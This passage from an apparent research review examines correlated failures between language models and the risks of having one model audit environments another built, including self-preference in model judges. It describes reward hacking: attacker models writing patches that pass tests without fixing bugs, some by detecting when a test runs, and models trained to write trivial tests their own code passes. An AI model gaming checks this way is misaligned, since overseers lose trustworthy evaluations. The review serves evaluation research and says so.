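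Plausible wrong options could also produce part of the capability trend. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, found that errors clustered on the wrong options closest to the right answer, especially in more capable models. A stronger model may rule out the implausible options that a weak model might choose, so its remaining errors fall on the most plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate this from other kinds of shared error. These errors are just as harmful to an audit, but switching to another model family will not help if every capable model tends to choose the same wrong option.

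Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. To correct for tempting wrong options, they measured how often other models' wrong answers coincided on each question. The average pair still agreed on errors more than this baseline predicted, by around 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model can still add to the excess.

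They also found a sign that two models will fail differently. They compressed the two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, which saves more space when the texts share more patterns. Excess agreement on the benchmarks averaged 0.167 among the pairs that shared the most patterns and 0.086 among those that shared the fewest. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate the pairs this way. The link between shared patterns and excess agreement is modest, but a developer could use this check on a closed model without knowing how it was trained.

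Faulty answer keys also distort the results, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. The distortion is greatest for accurate models, which make few real mistakes, so the key's errors become a large share of those counted. The table shows what happens when 3% of four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key and the two models' real errors are independent. With a perfect key, every row would show 33% and 0.

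| True accuracy of both models | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

A few bad labels can therefore look like a trend towards shared errors in better models. Bad labels probably explain little of the trend in CAPA on MMLU-Pro, where even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was right only about half the time, but they could explain more on easier tests like the one Helm used. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is the only one of these studies that checked the effect of bad labels directly, though it used a different kind of question, which asked for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

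The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in 24 models' errors that overall skill didn't explain. The strongest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions. The models still seemed to share some confident mistakes, and all four got the same six questions wrong, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

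Even a perfect multiple-choice exam would measure something different from an audit, because an auditor gets no list of options and must notice a fault that nobody has pointed out. When two auditors both overlook a fault, they agree by definition, so how often they agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both miss a fault. Exam results are more informative about a builder and an auditor, because the fault may depend on which wrong interpretation each of them chooses.

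### Results from code and open-ended work

Writing code is closer to building an environment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-case entry test. These 48 programs were then run on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. However, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

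Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Among pairs of failing programs written with different agent tools, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs written with the same tool. The tools mostly belonged to different developers, so switching developers reduced shared failures only a little. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle, which is closer to the misreading in the download example.

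A larger study of code contradicts the capability trend. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems and compared which tests each program failed. A score of 0 means that two programs fail the same tests as often as independent programs would. With no more than ten ordinary tests per problem, complete overlap would score 3 at most. The average pair scored 2.04, but stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40.

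Different programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. A majority vote of five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from one model. The contest problems had precise specifications, so the study doesn't measure how often models misread a vague instruction in the same way.

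Results on open-ended questions vary widely:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- In the study of numerical estimates, the average errors of 15 small models had correlations of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.
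- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 questions.
- *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models to count the items in a list. Some Qwen models' accuracy depended heavily on whether the number was odd or even, while Llama 70B tended to count too few.

The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 in the forecasting study and 0.12 in the study on response drift. The studies may have used different versions of the models, but such a large gap suggests that two models' similarity on one task is a poor predictor of their similarity on another.

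None of these 2026 studies repeats the CAPA comparison across weak and strong current models, so they do not show directly whether the capability trend has continued. The original result covers open models up to the generation of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, answering multiple-choice questions. In code, the best evidence suggests the opposite trend for models from different developers, with mistakes becoming less similar as models get stronger. Stronger models may avoid the simple bugs that weaker models share, and a program can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers. When models look for faults in environments, their mistakes could follow either pattern.

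## Faults in environments written by language models

A builder can make a mistake at any stage of constructing an environment. Some mistakes, such as a simulated server that never starts, show up as soon as anyone runs the environment. Others, like the misreading in the download example, can stay hidden even when everything runs.

### Where faults enter

Building an environment starts with a specification of what it should contain, which may come from documentation, a bug report or the builder's own idea. If the specification leaves something out, the builder has to guess. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 successive requests, based on real changes to 140 open-source Python projects. Language models, mostly Claude, wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added, so a test might require something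 the request did not mention. To find such cases, two models attempted every request without seeing the tests. Between them they solved 78%, and models then searched the rest for unstated requirements.

The builder sets up the simulated world next, and may leave out something the task needs, such as a checkout button, or leave in something that gives the answer away. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a code-breaking task whose hidden message came from sentences the agent could read.

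A task may have more than one right answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that people wrote for a simulated smartphone. One task is to find the city where most of the user's friends live, choosing the first alphabetically if there is a tie. Without that rule, a checker that expected one city would reject an equally good answer.

The reference solution can be wrong too, and a checker that copies its output will then reward the wrong answer. Even with a correct reference, a checker can accept wrong work or reject correct work. Froger and colleagues compared two checkers on 450 hand-labelled runs. When a language model alone judged each run, only 53% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. When a checker compared each action with human-written annotations, 99% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, but it also rejected 5% of the successful runs. The same test suite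 can make both mistakes. Rajan cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones.

The criteria in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) distinguish several reasons a correct program can fail a model-written test: the test may misread the specification or require an incidental detail, the specification may be vague or misleading, or the test may never have run properly. A test that never ran properly can be hard to tell from a strict one. Sion and April (2026, *Who Verifies the Builder?*) discovered after their experiment that their software had called some tests without the inputs they needed, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference.

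Filtering, the last step, can raise the share of faulty environments if the filter shares the builder's misreading. Suppose 100 environments contain the instruction to "retry up to three times". Half correctly require four requests (the first plus three retries), and half wrongly require three. A developer keeps an environment only if a solver passes it at least once in eight attempts, and the solver sends three requests 95% of the time and four requests 5% of the time. The solver will almost always pass a faulty environment but has only a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of passing a correct one. The filter therefore keeps all 50 faulty environments and about 17 of the correct ones, which raises the faulty share from 50% to about 75%.

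The table lists the main types of fault, with examples from the download environment.

| Fault | Example | What can expose it | Can a shared misreading hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task | The simulated server never starts | Running a solution | Only if the misread version is solvable |
| Leaked answer | The policy can open the folder with the tests | Searching the files and the records of attempts | No |
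| Checker too lax | The tests accept a program that sends three requests | Submitting wrong programs | Yes, if the auditor thinks those programs are right |
| Checker too strict | The tests reject a program that sends four requests | Submitting varied correct programs | Yes, if every program follows the misreading |
| Wrong reference answer | The solution sends three requests | Comparing it with an outside source | Yes |

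A single misreading can cause the last three faults together, as it does in the download environment. An auditor can also miss a leaked answer, but for a different reason, such as not thinking to open a particular folder.

### A study of synthetic websites

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* counted the defects in 500 websites generated by language models. The sites covered six domains, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Each had 15 to 30 pages, a database, and tasks whose completion a program could check against the database. The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects each. Structural defects included broken links, semantic defects included placeholder text where a price should be, and consistency defects included two prices for the same product. Feasibility defects, such as a missing button, were less frequent than structural and semantic ones but the most likely to make a task impossible.

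A program tested whether each task was feasible by searching for a sequence of actions that would satisfy its completion condition. It found one for 48.6% of the raw tasks. The researchers then ran a repair loop in which ordinary software checked links and data, and four GPT-4 checkers each looked for a different kind of defect. The loop repaired the most important defects first. After three rounds, the average number of defects had dropped from 12.4 to 4.2, and 90.7% of tasks were feasible. The table compares the finished method with simpler ones.

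| Method | Defects per site | Defects that block a task | Feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 12.4 | 4.9 | 48.6% |
| Ordinary software only | 9.8 | 4.1 | 53.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 6.2 | 2.7 | 70.4% |
| Majority vote of five GPT-4 reviews | 5.8 | 2.1 | 79.6% |
| Full method | 3.3 | 0.7 | 94.8% |

The single GPT-4 reviewer halved the number of defects but left more than half of those that blocked a task. It found 66.7% of the 1,286 defects that the researchers had labelled by hand on 80 raw sites, while the majority vote of five reviews found 73.6%. If the five reviews had been independent and every defect equally hard to find, the vote should have found about 79%, so the reviews probably tended to miss the same defects. The vote also used five times as much text as the single reviewer. Giving the checkers separate jobs worked better than repeating the same review. A cut-down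 version of the full method, which used about as much text as the single reviewer, made 87.4% of tasks feasible.

A feasible task can still have a completion condition that does not match its instruction. On one raw site, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page, the cart page was missing, and no button could complete the order. The repairs fixed these faults, but the task would still have counted as feasible if the $30 limit was meant to include delivery and the condition checked only the price of the mouse.

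The study cannot show whether a builder and an auditor from one family share blind spots. The checkers were all GPT-4, but the paper does not name the model that built the sites. The policy was a network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a language model.

### An audit of tests that accept wrong code

Rajan looked for lax checkers in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of real bug reports with the projects' own tests, and R2E-Gym, a training set of coding tasks built from past changes to real code. In the main experiment, an attacker model received a bug report, its tests and the first lines of the correct fix, and wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Each patch then ran in the task's own software setup.

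A passing patch may be a correct fix, so Rajan discarded copies of the reference fix and ran the remaining patches and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had chosen. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference on at least one input. The first version of the paper reported that 28.6% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were hackable. Comparing the patches with the reference lowered the rate to 22.4%, because on three of the tasks first counted as hackable, the only passing patches were the correct fix.

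| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the passing patches behaved correctly only when they detected that a test was running. Others returned stored answers or handled only the case in the test. The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. A patch can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable fix, so the right-hand column is the safer estimate. The 49 tasks came from only two projects.

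In R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable. The range is wide because Rajan had only excerpts of the patches and had to judge them by the attacker's description of its strategy.

The audit also examined recorded agent attempts that dataset makers had kept as training data because the final patch passed its tests. In one set, from SWE-smith, 19.4% of 873 patches gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. In a similar set from R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%. Models from a single family chose the inputs and did all the reviewing, and no person checked the verdicts.

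These rates don't count checkers that are too strict, because the audit starts from patches that pass. It would find no fault in the download environment, because a program that sends three requests passes but behaves like the reference, while a program that sends four fails and so is never audited. Over-strict tests can make a benchmark look better on this measure, since they leave an attacker fewer ways to pass. Rajan notes that OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions.

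Rajan found that when a model wrote new tests to block the exploits, some were too strict. Of 105 new tests with a clear result, 61.9% failed on the correct fix, for reasons such as a wrong file path or an assertion that reversed the program's intended behavior. Running the tests on a correct fix catches these errors. A model judge was much less reliable, rating 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired when execution confirmed only one. The attacker, test writer and judge all came from the same family, but the experiment had no judge from another family for comparison, so it cannot show whether sharing a family contributed to the errors.

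### When one model writes the code and its tests

Sion and April describe three ways a builder's own tests can mislead. The builder may fit its code to tests it can see. It may misread the specification, so that its code and tests contain the same error. Or it may write correct code but test only the cases it thought of.

Their experiment measured the effect of incomplete tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications, five times each, and wrote its own tests. The researchers ran those tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A second copy of Sonnet 5.5, which worked from the specification without seeing the builder's tests or reasoning, caught 95.4%. The second copy did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the rest. For example, the builder had correctly tied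 its duplicate-payment safeguard to the user but never tested this, so its tests accepted a version that tied the safeguard to the user's login session.

The builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, so there was no shared misreading to observe. The study does show that a fresh copy of the same model can catch omissions in the original's tests. When GPT-5.5 replaced the fresh copy, it caught no more faults than the builder's own tests, but it was the only model from another provider and may have been weaker at the task.

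Hidden tests based on the human developers' work located mistakes made by the ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. For all but one of the models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something the request had not asked them to change. Models sorted the failures by cause and no person checked the labels, but the labels suggest that the agents more often forgot to test something than misread the request.

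*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the model received inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. The remaining difficulty was probably in working out the correct result for those inputs, which a model would get wrong if it misread the intended behaviour.

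Seeing faulty code can also mislead a test writer. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing faulty code. On average, 3.84% of the tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, while 2.98% exposed it. A model that had not written the code could be misled in the same way. Hiding the code from the test writer would remove this influence.

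Training can encourage a model to write bad tests. According to *Code-A1* (2026), a model that earns rewards for both its code and its tests can write trivial tests that its own code will pass. The reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. This can happen even when the model understands the specification perfectly.

### Separating shared authorship from ordinary mistakes

Many of these faults have little to do with who wrote the environment. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came from human-run projects and still accepted wrong fixes. Vague instructions can mislead any reader. When Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents, failures clustered in a few conditions of the specification, and many involved values extremely close to a threshold.

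Failures on Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests cluster in the same way. All ten agents failed the same 16% of the 280 chains on their first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains that all ten failed would have been less than one. Some of these chains may contain faulty requests, since models both wrote and checked them. Whether or not they do, a developer could not remove these failures by replacing one of the ten models with another.

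Other errors seem specific to particular models. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand and found that individual models repeated the same faulty reasoning. For one problem, a single small Qwen model wrote 11 of the 34 partly correct programs. A weak model writes more faulty programs overall, so this concentration alone does not prove that the model has its own blind spot. But if that model also wrote the tests, it might well repeat its faulty reasoning in them.

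Shared authorship could also help, because model-written tests may be better at catching the mistakes that models usually make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests built mainly from model-generated data missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. The human-written bugs may instead have been harder to find, and the comparison does not show whether a model catches its own errors better than another model's.

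A study could measure the effect of shared authorship by having two models, A and B, each write code and tests, then running each model's tests on both models' faulty programs. In an invented example, A's tests are better overall, and one model's faults are harder to find than the other's.

| | A's tests miss | B's tests miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in A's code | 40% | 45% |
| Faults in B's code | 25% | 50% |

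A's tests miss 40% of A's faults and 25% of B's, while B's tests miss 50% of B's faults and 45% of A's. On average, each model's tests miss 45% of its own faults and 35% of the other model's, so shared authorship adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate after allowing for differences in ability and difficulty. A developer who looked only at A's faults would conclude that A's tests were the better choice, because they miss fewer of those faults than B's tests do.

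Cuadron and Gupta used a similar design for code review. Each of their ten models reviewed 109 wrong programs by every model, including itself, along with correct programs for the same requests. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three accepted fewer wrong programs but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Because all ten models reviewed poorly, shared authorship cannot explain most of the missed errors.

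*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case of a shared misreading. In a satellite-tracking project, two supposedly independent checks imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. The project had inferred the codes' meanings from the data and got some wrong. The errors were found on a second pass over the data, partly by reading the catalogue's own definitions. For the download environment, the equivalent check would be to run the original program that the documentation describes and count its requests.

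## How models judge work from their own family

An auditor can approve a faulty environment because it overrates work that resembles its own, or because it shares the builder's mistake and so misses the fault. In the download example, an auditor that shared the builder's misreading would approve the tests even if it had no bias towards its own family.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own work higher than its quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards the work of related models. False acceptance means approving work that is wrong. Both preference and shared blind spots can cause false acceptance, but they need different remedies. Rewriting a text in another style may hide who wrote it, but it doesn't correct a misread requirement.

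### Measuring preference

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to score it higher. They measured the preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own texts and its scores for other models' texts. But Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025) that an unbiased judge would show the same gap if it wrote better than the other models.

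Their own method adjusts for quality by using scores from people. In simplified form, it fits this equation:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s (if the judge wrote the text) + f (if a relative of the judge wrote it)

Each judge has its own a and b, which allow for judges that are more lenient than people or respond less strongly to differences in quality. The self-bias, s, is the extra score a judge gives its own work over equally good work by an unrelated model. The family bias, f, is the extra score that judges in a family give their relatives' work. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, and people score two texts 0.5 each. The judge then gives 0.65 to the text it wrote and 0.40 to the one by an unrelated model.

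Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers on criteria such as helpfulness, completeness and correctness. Three trained annotators also scored every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. The GPT and Claude judges overrated answers from other models in their family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet therefore favoured other Claude models' answers but hardly favoured their own, so family bias is not just a weaker form of self-bias.

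The self-bias was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. A shift of that size can change the order of two closely matched models, but in an accept-or-reject audit it would matter only for borderline cases. However, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on logical correctness, the criterion closest to an auditor's job, than on the other criteria.

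The estimates depend on accurate human scores, because the regression counts any real difference in quality that the annotators overlook as bias. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers scored near the top, so annotators would often agree by chance. A measure that corrects for this was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from other model families instead of human scores and found a similar pattern.

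### Comparing judges on the same work

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to have every judge assess the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues did this in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) with four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts and saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments across all judges. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model in that family, so no judge assessed its own answers.

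The table shows each family's support, which is the share of comparisons it won, counting a split decision as half a win. The last column can be calculated from the others because the support each judge gives averages 50% across the four families.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Its own judge's average support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|
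| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

Comparing one judge's verdicts across families is misleading because the verdicts reflect answer quality as well as any bias. The Qwen judge supported Qwen 16 points more than it supported other families, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But the whole panel rated Qwen's answers strongest and Yi's weakest. When the answers stay the same and only the judge changes, Qwen and Yi each gain 7.6 points from a judge in their own family. Gemma gains 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, and the overall estimate is 6.7.

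Awuni and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the odds that a judge picks an answer change when the answer comes from the judge's own family. The coefficient was 0.270 without controls and 0.301 after controlling for quality, length, similarity of style, the families in the comparison and the type of task. For two evenly matched answers, 0.301 corresponds to a 57.5% chance that the judge picks the answer from its own family, instead of 50%.

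The measure of quality in that regression came from the same panel of judges, so any taste the judges share would count as quality. As an outside check, two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Among the 248 of these with complete data, the coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. If better answers explained the preference, adding the human verdicts should have lowered the coefficient. The verdicts are a rough measure of quality, though, since the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs.

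Awuni and colleagues also tested whether judges favour text that is more predictable to them. A language model can assign a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a text, even one that another model wrote. Judges gave the typical token in an answer from their own family a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an answer from another family. When the researchers added this difference to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. For two evenly matched answers, that would reduce a judge's chance of picking its own family's answer from about 57% to 53%.

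The 61% drop does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because good writing may be easier to predict, and models that share training data may both write and value the same things. The test also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, the result shows how a judge could favour a model from its own family without identifying the author, since that model's text is more predictable to the judge.

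These judges also often picked a different winner when the two answers changed places, in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Gemma. Counting such cases as split decisions keeps a habit of picking the first answer from looking like family preference, but it also hides any real preference in those cases. The size of the family preference is less certain than its direction. The overall estimate rose from 6.7 points to 21.1 when the researchers kept only the consistent verdicts, but that selection gives some judges much more weight than others.

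Llama showed no family bias in *Play Favorites* but a small one in the other study. The studies used different versions of Llama, and one had models score answers while the other had them choose between two. A developer can't assume that a bias found in one kind of judging will be equally strong in another.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own work

A strong judge may prefer its own work because that work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, but a vote of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen underrated its own work by 2.2 points. A comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have suggested the opposite, because they gave Qwen's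 answers a win rate of 50.0%.

Chen and colleagues define self-preference as the difference between a judge's rating of its own work and an outside rating of the same work. On this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. Models trained to reason at length were not always less biased. Of three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the two reasoning models overrated themselves by 4.8 and 0.6 points, and the ordinary one by 2.6.

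The outside standard is the opinion of three other language models. It agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons, and if those models shared one of Qwen's mistakes, the method would count that mistake as quality. Tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, avoid this because the correct answer doesn't depend on the judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Wei-Lin Chen and others, used such tasks and, according to Awuni and colleagues, found that some self-preference reflects work that really is better.

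An invented example shows how known answers help. A judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 mathematics problems, and exactly one of the two answers to each problem is right. The judge's own answer is right on 70 problems, and it picks its own answer 75 times. A judge that made no mistakes would have picked its own answer 70 times, so the 75 choices alone do not show a strong bias. According to the answer key, the judge wrongly rejected its own answer on 7 of the 70 problems it had got right (10%) and wrongly picked it on 12 of the 30 it had got wrong (40%).

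The answer key shows when the judge was right to choose its own work, but not why it chose its own wrong answer 12 times. The judge may have preferred the familiar wording, or it may have repeated the calculation and made the same mistake.

### Changing the style and hiding the author

If familiar wording causes the preference, changing the wording should reduce it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each comparison in the same style, either attractive or humorous, without changing the content. The table shows each judge's bias before and after the rewrite, in percentage points.

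| Judge | New style | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-trained | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The bias fell by 30% to 61%, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers also contributes to it.

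Rewriting an environment is riskier than rewriting a conversational answer. The model that rewrites the download instruction might change "retry up to three times" to "make at most three requests". The instruction would then match the faulty tests, and an auditor who understood the original phrase correctly could no longer find a mismatch.

Training two models on the same data also reduced their preference for their own work. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points after training on the same conversations, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the versions their developers had trained separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared data made the models' answers and judgments more alike. That similarity could make audits less reliable, because models that judge alike may also miss the same faults. A low preference score is therefore not evidence that two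 models have different blind spots.

Hiding the author's name is simpler and doesn't alter the work, but the familiar wording remains. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) withheld the source of every answer in the main test of *Verification Mirage*, yet all six judges still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

### What a judge adds to a solver

Measures of preference don't show how much wrong work a model accepts, so false acceptance needs a different measure. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks with known answers. The benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. One model, the solver, answered each question, and another, the verifier, reasoned about the answer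 and marked it correct or incorrect.

Their measure is verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain estimates how much the results improve if the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. A developer who discards every environment that fails an audit and asks the builder for another does much the same.

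In the invented figures below, a solver gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and three judges each accept 90% of the right ones.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | 8 | 87% | 27 points |
| 60% | 54 | 24 | 69% | 9 points |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60% | 0 |

The last judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. Such a judge can still have high accuracy. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has zero gain. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 solver-judge pairings, giving each solver up to ten attempts to produce an answer the judge accepted. The formula predicted the actual improvement well, and better after ten attempts than after three.

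The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked those of other models in their family, and largest when they checked another family's. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest solvers, checking their own answers produced almost no gain.

Models that were more accurate solvers accepted wrong answers from themselves and their family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Reasoning training had a similar effect. It made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 better at solving problems, by 8.2% and 35.4% on average, and less likely to reject their own right answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. Their gain from checking answers fell for their own work and rose for other families' work.

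Lu and colleagues think that strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check while solving. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A solver that corrects the mistakes it can detect leaves only those it can't, as does the builder that repairs its own drafts before an audit. A strong model can therefore judge most work fairly and still miss the few mistakes left in its own, which could explain why the larger judges in *Beyond the Surface* showed less self-preference while the stronger solvers here let more of their own errors through.

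Similarity also mattered between models from different families. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' written solutions were and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The pattern was the same when they measured similarity by how predictable the solver's text was to the judge, which is close to the measure in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges therefore tend to prefer answers written in familiar text and are more likely to accept them when they are wrong, although neither study shows that familiarity causes either tendency.

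The gains also depended on the task. They were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and smaller for factual questions, where a judge needs the same knowledge as the solver. Some faults in environments can likewise be easier to catch than to avoid, but others require the auditor to know what the builder needed to know. A misread instruction is one of these, because the auditor has to understand the same phrase.

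Part of the trend among strong models may be unrelated to family. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its gain is 25 points when the solver is right half the time, but only about 6 points when the solver is right 90% of the time. A strong model's relatives tend to be strong solvers too, which leaves less room for a gain within the family. Their errors may also come from harder questions and be harder for any judge to spot. The comparison does not adjust for either effect. Both matter less for the averages over all 21 judges, because roughly the same mix of solvers appears in each setting.

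The study's family labels also make the comparison less clear. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, yet the study treats judgments between them and Qwen2.5 as cross-family. If related models share blind spots, this labeling makes the advantage of an unrelated judge look smaller than it is.

### Whose errors a judge accepts

Jin and colleagues separate errors that all models find hard to detect from errors that are hard to detect for the model that made them. They gave six open models that can read images five sets of questions about medical images such as X-rays and tissue slides. All six models then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers, producing 122,364 judgments, so every judgment that accepted an answer was a mistake.

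A regression controlled for how readily each judge accepts answers, how convincing each model's errors are to judges in general, and how hard each question is. It estimated how much the odds of accepting a wrong answer changed when the judge had written that answer itself. The six odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, and all were statistically significant. A judge that would accept a given wrong answer from another model half the time would accept its own about 70% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% of the time at 8.53.

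General self-preference could also produce this result, since a model that favours all its own answers will also favour the wrong ones. To test for this, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the same 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models', after adjustments.

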